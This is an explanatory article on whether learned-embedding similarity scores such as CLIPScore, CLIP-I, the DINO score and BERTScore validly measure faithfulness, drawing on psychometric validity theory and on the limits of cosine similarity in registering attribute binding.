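# Validity of learned-embedding similarity scores as automatic judges of faithfulness

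## What is an embedding similarity score, and what is it asked to judge?

An embedding similarity score measures how alike two items are, such as an image and a sentence. A neural network turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. Researchers use these scores to automatically grade the faithfulness of a generative model's output, which is the degree to which it agrees with whatever it should follow. For example, they use them to judge whether a picture shows what its prompt requested, whether a personalised image still shows the same dog, or whether a summary agrees with its article.

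Suppose a user gives a text-to-image model the prompt "the purple dog is laying across a flower bed", a sample from *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024), and an evaluation script scores the resulting image's similarity to the prompt at 0.31. That is an ordinary score for an image that matches its text. In the paper, real photographs scored an average of 0.306 against their own captions, and the averages for images from four generators ranged from 0.289 to 0.317. A score of 0.31 is therefore not a failing grade, nor does it mean that the image satisfies about a third of the prompt. It also does not show whether the dog is purple. Interpreting the score further requires knowing how the network learned to compare images with text and which formula produced the number.

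### Encoders, embeddings and the cosine

An encoder is a trained neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the item's embedding. One common encoder produces 512 numbers for every input, whether it is a crowded street scene or a four-word caption. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning. Training shapes where the vectors lie relative to one another, and a similarity score is calculated from those relative positions.

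The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths.

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products of their components are 12 and 12, which sum to 24. Both vectors have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling b to (8, 6) doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. If b is (4, −3), the products cancel and the cosine is 0, a right angle. If b is (−3, −4), it points the opposite way from a and the cosine is −1. The purple dog's 0.31 corresponds to an angle of roughly 72 degrees. Given how the encoder learned, this seems a better match than the angle alone suggests.

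### How training decides what counts as similar

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, the encoder pair behind most image–text scores, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs collected from the internet. Each training step computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text in a batch of N pairs, giving N² values. Training raises the values for the N true pairs and lowers them for the N² − N mismatched pairs. Their batches held 32,768 true pairs, so each step included more than a billion mismatched ones.

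For each image, training multiplies the cosines by a scaling factor and converts them into probabilities over all the texts in the batch. The loss is small when the true text receives most of the probability. Training repeats this calculation for each text over all the images. It also adjusts the scaling factor, up to a cap of 100.

This arithmetic explains why good matches have such modest cosines. At the cap, suppose the true caption has a cosine of 0.3 and the other 32,767 captions each have 0.1. The true caption's weight is then e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times that of each other caption, which gives it more than 99.99% of the probability. Training therefore has almost no reason to move the matching pair's cosine closer to 1. CLIP is trained to score the true caption above the others in the batch, and the size of the cosine itself is a by-product.

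DINO, by contrast, is trained on unlabelled images without any text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) call the method self-distillation in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. Two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image. The teacher gets only large crops, which typically cover more than half of the image, while the student also gets small ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and training adjusts the student's distribution to match the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could match by giving the same output for every image, so Caron and colleagues shift and sharpen the teacher's outputs to prevent this.

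DINO treats two images as similar if they could pass for crops of the same picture, while CLIP treats them as similar if the same captions would suit them. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two different yellow clocks. Their descriptions would be nearly identical, so CLIP's training does little to make it separate them, whereas DINO's training encourages it to capture what is distinctive about each image. But DINO is also trained to ignore some differences, because Caron and colleagues altered the colours of the crops and blurred them, and the student still had to match the teacher. Evidence on subject preservation is needed to judge how far the yellow-clock argument holds in practice.

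### The formulas

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the best-known image–text score. With v the CLIP embedding of an image and c that of a caption,

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues observed cosines from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4 and never a negative one, so they stretched the range to run from about 0 to about 1. A cosine above 0.4 gives a score above 1. They chose the factor for CLIP ViT-B/32 and warned that larger versions of CLIP could have a different spread. They built the score to grade machine-written captions of existing photographs. Others then used it to grade generated images against their prompts, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes.

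Work on personalised images, in which a model learns a specific pet or object from a few photographs, uses three related scores. Ruiz and colleagues define CLIP-T as the average cosine between the CLIP embeddings of prompt and image, without the factor of 2.5. CLIP-I compares images with images. Over all pairs of a generated image g and a real image r of the subject,

CLIP-I = average of cos(E(g), E(r))

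where E is CLIP's image encoder. The DINO score is the same average with a DINO encoder as E.

BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares two texts token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The encoder gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Let x be a reference text with tokens xᵢ and y a candidate text with tokens yⱼ.

Recall R = average over i of maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

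Precision P = average over j of maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall matches each reference token to the most similar token in the candidate, and precision matches each candidate token to the most similar token in the reference. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more. Zhang and colleagues wanted a metric that credits paraphrase. For the reference "people like foreign cars", older metrics that count shared words score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is the paraphrase.

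### One cosine, several printed values

The purple dog's score of 0.31 was a plain cosine, but the script could have printed the same result in other ways. The table shows three common conventions for writing a cosine of 0.306, the CLIP-T value that Ruiz and colleagues report for their best system.

| Convention | Formula | Printed value |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-T, as in Ruiz and colleagues | cos | 0.306 |
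| Hundred-point scale | max(100 × cos, 0) | 30.6 |
| CLIPScore, as in Hessel and colleagues | 2.5 × max(cos, 0) | 0.765 |

Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the documentation for a software package that computes the metric, defines the hundred-point version. The confusion persists in *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026), which attributes a formula of 100 times the cosine to Hessel and colleagues. Mixing up the versions can reverse a conclusion. If the script had applied the 2.5 factor before printing 0.31, the underlying cosine would have been 0.124, far below the average for matching pairs.

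BERTScore has a similar complication. Its raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (R − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.92 becomes 0.47. Rescaling doesn't change how systems rank, but a reader who compares a rescaled score with a raw one could mistake the difference for a large drop in quality.

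The bottom of the scale is also above zero in practice. In Lightning AI's worked examples, an image of random noise scores 24.4 out of 100 against the text "a photo of a cat". Hugging Face's *Evaluating Diffusion Models*, a practitioner guide now marked as outdated, used the same encoder on six generated images and reported a mean score of 35.7 against their prompts. The gap is only about eleven points, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differ. Scores between two images are much higher. In Lightning AI's examples, two unrelated noise images score 99.5 against each other, so a CLIP-I of 0.81 and a CLIP-T of 0.31 don't show that a system preserves subjects better than it follows prompts.

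Even scores with the same name and scale may come from different procedures. Ruiz and colleagues computed the DINO score with a small encoder from the original DINO family. *DivRL* (2026) uses a base-sized DINOv2, a later encoder, on whole images, including backgrounds. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) also uses DINOv2, to grade generated video, but crops each frame to the subject first. *Custom Forcing* (2026) averages the embeddings of a video's frames and then takes the cosine with each reference image, which can give a different score from averaging the cosines of individual frames. For example, if two frames have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the reference is (1, 0), the cosine of the averaged vector is 0.71, while the average of the two cosines is 0.5. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

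### Faithful to what?

The purple dog example concerns prompt match, which is how faithful an image is to the text that requested it. CLIPScore and CLIP-T are used to measure this. The prompt specifies a dog, its colour and where it lies, but leaves other details open, such as the breed or the weather. A faithful image can fill in those details in any way.

Subject preservation is faithfulness to the identity of a subject in reference images. If a user supplies photographs of her own terrier, an image of any other terrier is a failure, even if it matches the prompt. CLIP-I and the DINO score are used to measure subject preservation, which can conflict with faithfulness to the prompt. A system that returns one of the reference photographs has a cosine similarity of 1 with that photograph but ignores the prompt. Li and Zhu (2026) describe a milder form of this problem in *Diffu-LoRA*, where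 a model adapted to a few photographs may overfit to their backgrounds or poses and respond less well to new prompts. Their experiments examine both subject fidelity and prompt alignment. Ruiz and colleagues likewise asked survey participants about identity and prompt match in separate questions.

A text output is faithful if the source supports what it asserts. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, call faithfulness essential for summarisation. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore by comparing translations and captions with human-written references, and did not design it to measure faithfulness. To score faithfulness, an evaluator replaces the reference with the source document. Precision is then a more natural measure than recall, because a good summary omits most of its source and recall would penalise the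 omissions. Faithfulness is distinct from truth, because a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake.

None of these properties is the same as realism, beauty or general preference. A clumsy crayon drawing of a purple dog on a flower bed matches the prompt better than a superb photograph of a brown dog, and a fluent summary can contain an invented figure. People asked which output they prefer will weigh all of these qualities together, so they may not choose the most faithful one. Hessel and colleagues found that people rated captions written with a "personality" more engaging than literal descriptions in 65% of comparisons, while CLIPScore ranked the literal description higher in 80%. Favouring the literal caption is a defect in a measure of engagement, but it may be appropriate in a measure of faithfulness. Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *A Survey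 of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* that when a generator improves on human preference, its outputs need not become more relevant to the text.

### Why the scores spread

The most obvious reason to use embedding similarity scores is speed. Hessel and colleagues processed about 4,000 image–caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. At that rate, the 3,000 images in Ruiz and colleagues' evaluation suite would take 45 seconds, whereas their survey on subject identity needed 72 people and 1,800 answers to compare two methods. Lu and colleagues note that newer automatic methods, which use question-answering systems or large multimodal models, often require substantial computation, and they still describe CLIP-based metrics as widely adopted.

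The scores are also repeatable, because an encoder gives the same image the same score each time, whereas Lan and colleagues observe that human evaluation is hard to reproduce. However, the generated images can still vary between runs. Hugging Face's guide reports mean scores of 35.7 and 34.9 for two runs of one generator on the same six prompts with different random starting points.

Many embedding similarity scores need no reference answer. Older caption metrics required several human-written captions per image, which are expensive to collect and never cover all the good ways to describe a scene. Generated images are even harder to judge against a reference, because there is no correct picture of, for example, a purple dog to compare them with. CLIPScore needs only the image and the prompt, while CLIP-I and the DINO score need only the image and the photographs the user has already supplied.

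Finally, the image scores are differentiable. A developer can compute how to change each pixel to raise the cosine, and so can use the score as a training target as well as a test. This doesn't work directly for text generators, because words are discrete, but they can be trained on the score with reinforcement learning, which needs only a numerical reward. Hessel and colleagues suggested using CLIPScore as a reward for caption generators in the same paper that introduced it as a metric.

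## What would make such a score a valid measure of faithfulness?

A person can judge how well the purple dog matches the prompt, and a script can compute a cosine, but neither measures faithfulness as directly as a ruler measures length. Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, and they call such properties constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what that evidence must include.

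### What a correlation with ratings leaves open

Correlation with human ratings is the usual defence of an automatic metric, but it does not by itself establish what the metric measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but not for a tester who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take a failed exam badly. An experimenter can check by making students sweat over a threat to their money instead. If the test measures ambition, the correlation should change.

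If CLIPScore correlated at 0.50 with people's ratings of prompt match, it might reflect everything the prompt specifies or only whether the right objects appear. Objects alone could produce the correlation, because a generator that manages a dog on a flower bed often gets the colour right too. To test whether the score also reflects colour, an experimenter can take an image generated from the prompt "a purple dog on a flower bed" and recolour the dog brown, leaving the rest of the image alone. If CLIPScore reflects whether the colour matches the prompt, this edit should lower the score for the original prompt and raise it for "a brown dog on a flower bed". A rise with the second prompt would rule out the possibility that purple pixels score well whatever the prompt.

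Cronbach and Meehl's name for the web of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observable things is a nomological network. For prompt match, a first sketch might contain these laws:

- Changing something the prompt specifies lowers prompt match.
- Changing a detail the prompt leaves open, such as the dog's breed, has no effect.
- Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning has no effect.
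- Images made for a prompt match it better, on average, than images made for other prompts.

Anyone who claims that CLIPScore measures prompt match must expect the score to roughly follow these laws. Cronbach and Meehl held that a tester can't keep such a claim after repeated negative results. They also noted that people who use a construct must share roughly the same network of laws before evidence can persuade them all. If one lab counts an unrequested cat on the flower bed as a failure of prompt match and another doesn't, a metric that doesn't penalize the cat may satisfy only one of them.

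"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls for testers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. For example, suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation applies to CLIPScore. If it correlated at 0.40 with realism in a set of images where realism and prompt match are unrelated, at least 16% of its reliable variation would be irrelevant to prompt match.

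### Agreeing with the right things, and only those

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished two kinds of evidence for a measure's validity. Convergent evidence shows that different methods of measuring the same property agree, and discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other properties. A test can fail for lack of discriminant evidence alone. In a 1920 case they cite, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. This is far higher than anyone would expect the correlation between actual intelligence and voice to be, which suggests that raters' general impressions of the teachers influenced both ratings. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

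Every score therefore mixes the property, or trait, with the method of measuring it. To separate them, Campbell and Fiske proposed a multitrait-multimethod table, which lists the correlations among several traits that an investigator has measured by several methods. The smallest version has two of each. For personalised images, the traits could be prompt match and subject preservation, and the methods could be CLIP cosines and human ratings:

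| | CLIP-T | CLIP-I | Rated prompt match | Rated identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-T | reliability | | | |
| CLIP-I | same method, different trait | reliability | | |
| Rated prompt match | **same trait, different method** | different trait and method | reliability | |
| Rated identity | different trait and method | **same trait, different method** | same method, different trait | reliability |

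The correlations in bold are the convergent evidence, and they should be well above zero. Each should also exceed the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method. More strictly, it should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should correlate with one another in a similar pattern whichever methods the investigator uses. This last check is informative only with at least three traits.

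A measure should correlate more strongly with a different method of measuring the same trait than with measures of other traits that use its own method, but measures often fail this requirement. In 1934 data on schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected a great deal besides courtesy. No single correlation could have shown this, so a lone correlation between CLIPScore and human ratings can't show whether CLIPScore has the same problem.

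Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity at two ends of a scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. On that scale, agreement between two sizes of CLIP is close to a reliability check. Agreement between CLIP-I and the DINO score is somewhat better evidence of validity because the encoders learned from different tasks, but both scores take the cosine of two whole-image embeddings and could share that method's weaknesses. Agreement with people who looked at the dogs is stronger evidence than either.

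### Missing parts and irrelevant influences

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, brought the different kinds of evidence together in his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. He named two main threats to validity and expected both in every assessment.

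Construct under-representation occurs when a score fails to reflect part of its construct. CLIPScore would have this fault if it reflected the presence of the dog and the flower bed but not which was lying on which. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in a score caused by something other than the construct, and it can raise or lower scores. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. Likewise, a crayon drawing might get a lower CLIPScore than an equally faithful photograph if the encoder handled drawings badly. Stray clues in an exam can raise marks, and an image with the prompt written across it might similarly score too high.

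Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but belongs in a test of the broader construct American teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, an image's beauty is irrelevant to how well it matches the prompt, but becomes relevant if a developer claims that the score measures what users like.

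Messick also thought that a scoring rule should combine the parts of a performance as the construct combines them. His example was an algebra test whose total lets strong work on some skills make up for weak work on others, even though a student may need all of them for the next course. A cosine similarly adds up the products of hundreds of corresponding entries, so a strong match in some entries can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Prompt match doesn't obviously work that way. If a user asked for a purple dog and got a brown one, a beautiful flower bed in the same image does little to make up for the wrong color.

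The most disputed part of Messick's account concerns the consequences of using a score. He held that a bad outcome counts against the validity of a use only when a flaw in the measurement caused it. Suppose a company discards images with low CLIPScores and finds that it has thrown away nearly all its drawings. The measurement is at fault if the encoder marked the drawings down for being drawings. If they really did match their prompts less well, the company instead has a policy question about how many drawings it wants.

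### From a score to a decision

Suppose a lab runs two generators on 200 prompts, averages the CLIPScores and releases the generator with the higher average. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, would have the lab write out the argument that leads from the scores to the release, and then examine each step. It might go like this:

1. The script applied the intended encoder and formula to every image.
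2. The difference would also appear with other prompts and other random seeds.
3. A higher average CLIPScore means that the images match their prompts better.
4. A better match is a good enough reason to release this generator.

A careful lab could have excellent evidence for the first two steps and none for the third. More prompts would add evidence only for the second step.

Kane argues that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. It takes less evidence to show that CLIPScore can tell a matching image from a random one than to show that it can rank two strong generators whose averages differ by 0.005. Kane also argues that evidence for an interpretation doesn't automatically justify a use, though the interpretation may still be sound if the use fails, and that when the use changes, the evidence has to change too. When Hessel and colleagues suggested CLIPScore as a training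 reward, that was a new use, and a correlation on captions that nobody had optimised for the score could not justify it. Cronbach and Meehl had similarly argued that if coaching raises test marks but not performance in school, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

### Can a score be valid for the wrong reason?

Messick and Kane treated validity as a property of an interpretation or use of scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, treated it as a property of the test itself. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, a correlation is at best a clue to validity. They wanted researchers to study the process by which the attribute affects the scores, and to spend less effort on how the attribute relates to other attributes.

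An image–text cosine that responded only to sharpness would still correlate with ratings of prompt match across a range of generators, because better generators tend to produce sharper images and also to follow prompts more closely. Under Borsboom and colleagues' conditions, it would not be a valid measure of prompt match, however high the correlation, though it might be a valid measure of sharpness.

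Messick and Kane would also reject the claim that this cosine measures prompt match, because an obvious rival explanation fits the data and discriminant evidence would expose it. But their approach leaves room for using the cosine as a quick guess at how people would rank ordinary generators. A lab could argue that sharpness and prompt match have been correlated so far, and that it will keep checking. That argument is sound until somebody builds a generator that makes sharp pictures but ignores its prompts, which the cosine would rank near the top. A researcher who had studied what affects the score would have foreseen this problem, but a lab following Kane would have foreseen it only if it had listed the continued correlation between sharpness and prompt match as one of its assumptions.

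Real embedding scores are more likely to be partly valid. If CLIPScore responds to objects but not to their colours, then some differences in how well an image matches its prompt change the score and others don't. The two causal conditions, as stated, set no threshold for how much of the attribute must affect the score. Messick's vocabulary is more useful here because under-representation comes in degrees.

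Researchers still disagree about what validity is. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, defend a causal concept of validity and object to guidelines that tie validity to interpretations unrelated to measurement. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the causal account with Messick and Kane's inferential account and Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account as guides to testing whether language models can reason, and favors the nomological one.

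Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding for this purpose. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. He thinks the inferential account gives too little help in working out what "reasoning" means. He therefore prefers nomological networks, and wants researchers to draw one up before they build a benchmark. Borsboom objects that few, if any, psychological terms have a place in a network that identifies them unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are thin because it's hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can run one model on many more tasks.

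His worry about existence is less serious for the faithfulness of a single image. The colour of a dog is a fact about the picture, and an experimenter can change it and see how the score responds. The causal conditions are therefore much easier to test for an image's colours and counts than for a model's reasoning, though a prompt for "a melancholy afternoon" raises the same difficulty. His complaint about the inferential account applies fully here, because the third step in the lab's argument uses the phrase "match their prompts better" and the argument never defines it. He also mentions proposals to combine the accounts, which seems right for embedding scores. Researchers can use a network to define prompt match, controlled edits to test what moves the score, and then an argument like the lab's to judge whether that is enough for the decision at hand.

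### How noise limits a correlation

Human ratings vary for accidental reasons. A rater gets tired, or clicks the wrong box. This lowers the correlation that even an excellent metric can reach, and classical test theory gives the size of the effect. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E

The error averages zero and is independent of T, so the variance of X is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability is the share that comes from T:

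reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

A "true score" is the average that the same procedure would give over endless repetitions. The name is misleading because this average includes any bias the raters share. If they all favour pretty images, the ratings can be highly reliable and still measure something other than faithfulness.

Now correlate a metric with human ratings. If the random errors on the two sides are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance, but they do increase both variances, so the correlation shrinks:

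observed correlation = correlation of true scores × √(reliability of metric × reliability of ratings)

Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and the metric has no random error. Even if the metric correlated perfectly with the raters' true scores, it would correlate with their ratings at only √0.64 = 0.80. An observed correlation of 0.48 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60 between the metric and the raters' true scores.

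Inconsistency among the raters may therefore explain part of a low correlation. If the evaluator tripled the number of raters behind each rating, reliability would rise from 0.64 to (3 × 0.64) / (1 + 2 × 0.64) = 0.84, by the standard formula for averaging. The same metric's expected correlation would then rise from 0.48 to 0.55. This makes it hard to compare correlations from studies with different numbers of raters.

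The same arithmetic complicates the human ceiling, the agreement among raters that researchers often use as a benchmark for a metric. Two independent sets of these ratings would correlate with each other at only 0.64, because both contain noise. A noiseless metric could correlate with either set at 0.70 and so appear to outperform the human raters. Its correlation with the raters' true scores would be 0.875, which is high but leaves room for systematic mistakes that the raters don't make.

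A cosine score is repeatable, so it adds almost no noise of its own. A generator's average score is noisier because it depends on which prompts the evaluator chose and which images the generator happened to produce.

### Validity theory in AI evaluation

Most of this theory reached AI evaluation only recently. In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach published a set of validity checks for computational systems that later work has adopted. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argued that evaluators should identify constructs and then design tests for them, rather than keep adding tasks. They also warned against giving AI systems psychological tests written for people. For instance, reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a language model's answers.

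Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the theory to the metrics themselves. Their framework, MetricEval, sets four requirements:

- **Stability:** the metric gives the same output the same score when someone runs it again.
- **Consistency:** scores from different parts of a test set agree about which systems are better.
- **Construct validity:** the scores relate to other measures as theory predicts, which multitrait-multimethod tables and factor analysis can test.
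- **Concurrent validity:** the scores correlate with a criterion that researchers have already validated, such as expert ratings.

They tried it on 16 types of summarisation metric, including embedding-based ones, using 1,700 summaries that 17 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency here means agreement with the source article, so it is the dimension that corresponds to faithfulness.

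Most of the metrics were highly stable. Exceptions included versions of G-Eval, which has a language model grade each summary, some of which fell below the conventional reliability threshold of 0.9. Metrics that count shared word sequences depended more on which articles were in the test set when the sequences were longer. Xiao and colleagues also used reliability to calculate a margin of error. For METEOR, an older word-matching metric, the systems' averages had a standard deviation of 0.38 and a consistency of 0.966, which gives a standard error of 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07. They would give little weight to a gap between two systems smaller than 0.07. Because both systems' scores have errors, about 0.10 is arguably a better threshold.

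Xiao and colleagues' results show that a high correlation with expert ratings is not enough to make a metric valid, because the metric may correlate just as strongly with qualities it isn't meant to measure. A version of G-Eval meant to grade coherence correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with both fluency and relevance. SummaQA, a metric based on answering questions, responded only to consistency. Xiao and colleagues preferred it for measuring consistency, even though the version of G-Eval for consistency correlated slightly better with the experts' ratings. These correlations compare just 17 systems, so small differences between them mean little, and they don't show how well any metric judges a single summary.

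Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start further back, with the definition of what an evaluator wants to measure. They adapt a framework from political science that has four levels. Applied to the purple dog, it looks like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | everything people might mean by an image "matching" its prompt |
| Systematized concept | an explicit definition, such as the share of the prompt's objects, attributes and relations that the image shows |
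| Measurement instrument | a CLIP encoder, a formula and a rule for averaging |
| Measurement | 0.31 |

An evaluator who goes straight from a loose idea of faithfulness to a CLIP cosine skips the second level, the explicit definition. The encoder's training data then determines which parts of a prompt count and how much, without anyone deliberately choosing this. Wallach and colleagues add that an explicit definition lets people who aren't machine-learning specialists, such as users or policymakers, debate it. For example, they could object that a definition leaves out colour, even though few of them could object to a cosine.

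They recommend examining the result with the checks from Jacobs and Wallach: face, content, convergent, discriminant, predictive, hypothesis and consequential validity. Face validity is whether a measure looks reasonable, and they advise supplementing it with less subjective evidence. They also insist that evaluators repeat the examination whenever they use an instrument in a new setting. This applies to CLIPScore, which was first used to score captions and later to score generated images.

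A related proposal from 2024, *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities, risks and impacts*, would frame every such task as measuring the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For an image generator, that might be how well, on average, its images match its users' prompts. A test set full of prompts for purple dogs is a weak basis for that measurement, because users may seldom ask for one and a metric may work differently on strange prompts than on ordinary ones.

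### Are human ratings a sound standard?

All of this depends on human ratings, and one could reasonably object that they are just another measure with faults of their own. Cronbach and Meehl raised this objection in 1955, using the example of a psychologist who checks whether counting the dots in a test figure is a sign of compulsive rigidity by comparing it with a psychiatrist's ratings. One rather easy-going patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid, and the deciding factor was that he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously a better sample of rigidity than counting dots, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong.

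The expert ratings in the summarisation study have a fault of this kind. Each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at between 0.65 and 0.71, nearly as high as the agreement between different experts on the same quality (0.69 to 0.81). The experts had separate definitions for the two qualities but apparently rated something common to both. A metric tuned to those ratings would also fail to separate coherence from relevance. The ratings of consistency with the source were more distinct: different experts agreed at between 0.68 and 0.79, while the same expert's ratings of consistency and fluency correlated at 0.52 or less. However, one of the three experts did not clearly separate consistency from relevance, and those ratings correlated at 0.67. So people can judge faithfulness as a separate quality, at least with training and a clear question, but an evaluator has to check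 that they did.

A metric should not automatically overrule people when the two disagree. Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to show how an instrument can justifiably replace human judgment. People first understood temperature as how hot things felt, and the mercury column first mattered because it roughly agreed with touch. It replaced touch because observers could agree on its readings, it made other regularities sharper (samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading), and the kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands with heat.

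CLIPScore roughly agrees with raters, and its scores are perfectly repeatable. The other two steps are harder. The score would have to track prompt match more consistently than raters do, falling whenever the dog turns brown and staying the same when only the breed changes. We would also need to explain why it does so. CLIP's training provides only part of the explanation, because picking the right caption out of 32,768 seldom requires noticing every detail if few of the others describe a similar scene. When the score and the raters disagree about an ordinary image, repeatability is no reason to side with the score. Edited images are more useful for settling such disagreements, because the person who recoloured the dog already knows which version matches the prompt.

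## What can the cosine between two vectors register, and what does it miss?

CLIP can usually pick the right caption out of a batch without encoding every detail, and this affects which differences its cosine reflects. For a picture of a dog on a flower bed, an encoder that registers only "dog" and "flowers" will nearly always find the right caption. It would need to encode which one is on top only if the batch also contained a caption like "a flower bed on a dog", and such captions are rare.

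Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how well models can match photographs to captions without information about order. A bag of words is a text's words without their order. The researchers shuffled the words of every caption in two standard sets of captioned photographs, then had CLIP and similar models match the photographs to the shuffled captions. Most models lost little accuracy, and they also lost little when the researchers cut each photograph into nine patches and rearranged them. Yet when CLIP chose between captions such as "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky", it was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

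From this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues inferred that a model can also reach a low training loss without learning word order. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves a version of that claim. "Binding" here means registering which attribute belongs to which object. Lo simplifies the training so that each image comes with its true caption and one wrong one. Let S be any scoring rule, and S̄ the same rule with its scores averaged over all captions that use the same words, so that it ignores binding. Then the losses satisfy

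L(S̄) − L(S) ≤ (π + π′) log 2 + e^(−(Δ − 2R))

where π is the chance that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap of the true one, and π′ is the chance that a random wrong caption happens to use the same words. Δ is the margin by which S separates captions with different words, and R is the most its score varies among captions with the same words. The last term is negligible when Δ is much larger than 2R. If one wrong caption in 10,000 uses the same words as the true one, ignoring binding costs at most about 0.00007, whereas guessing costs 0.69. CLIP's batches hold many wrong captions for each image, so the numbers are only illustrative. The best possible scorer does still learn binding, but training offers almost no reward for it. The theorem holds for any architecture, so a bigger encoder doesn't escape it.

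### A toy model

Suppose the embedding of the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere" is the sum of four perpendicular unit vectors, one each for red, cube, blue and sphere, plus a binding vector of length 0.5. The binding vector is perpendicular to the other four and is different for each pairing of colours with shapes. If image embeddings follow the same rule, an image that matches the prompt perfectly has a cosine of 1 with it.

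The prompt's squared length is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. An image with the colours swapped shares the four unit vectors but not the binding vector, so its cosine is 4/4.25. An image of only the red cube shares two unit vectors and has a squared length of 2.25, so its cosine is 2/√(4.25 × 2.25).

| Image | Cosine with the prompt |
|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 1.00 |
| Blue cube, red sphere | 0.94 |
| Green cube, blue sphere | 0.71 |
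| Red cube only | 0.65 |

The score falls far more when an object is missing than when both objects have the wrong colour. Making the binding vector longer doesn't change which image scores lower. If the vector has length L, the cosine for the image with swapped colours is 2√((2 + L²)/(4 + L²)) times the cosine for the image with the missing sphere, and this ratio is never below 1.41.

The order comes from giving colours and shapes separate vectors. An encoder could instead give "red cube" its own direction, perpendicular to "blue cube". The swapped image would then score 0, and the red cube alone 0.71. A cosine can therefore reflect binding if the encoder has learned suitable vectors.

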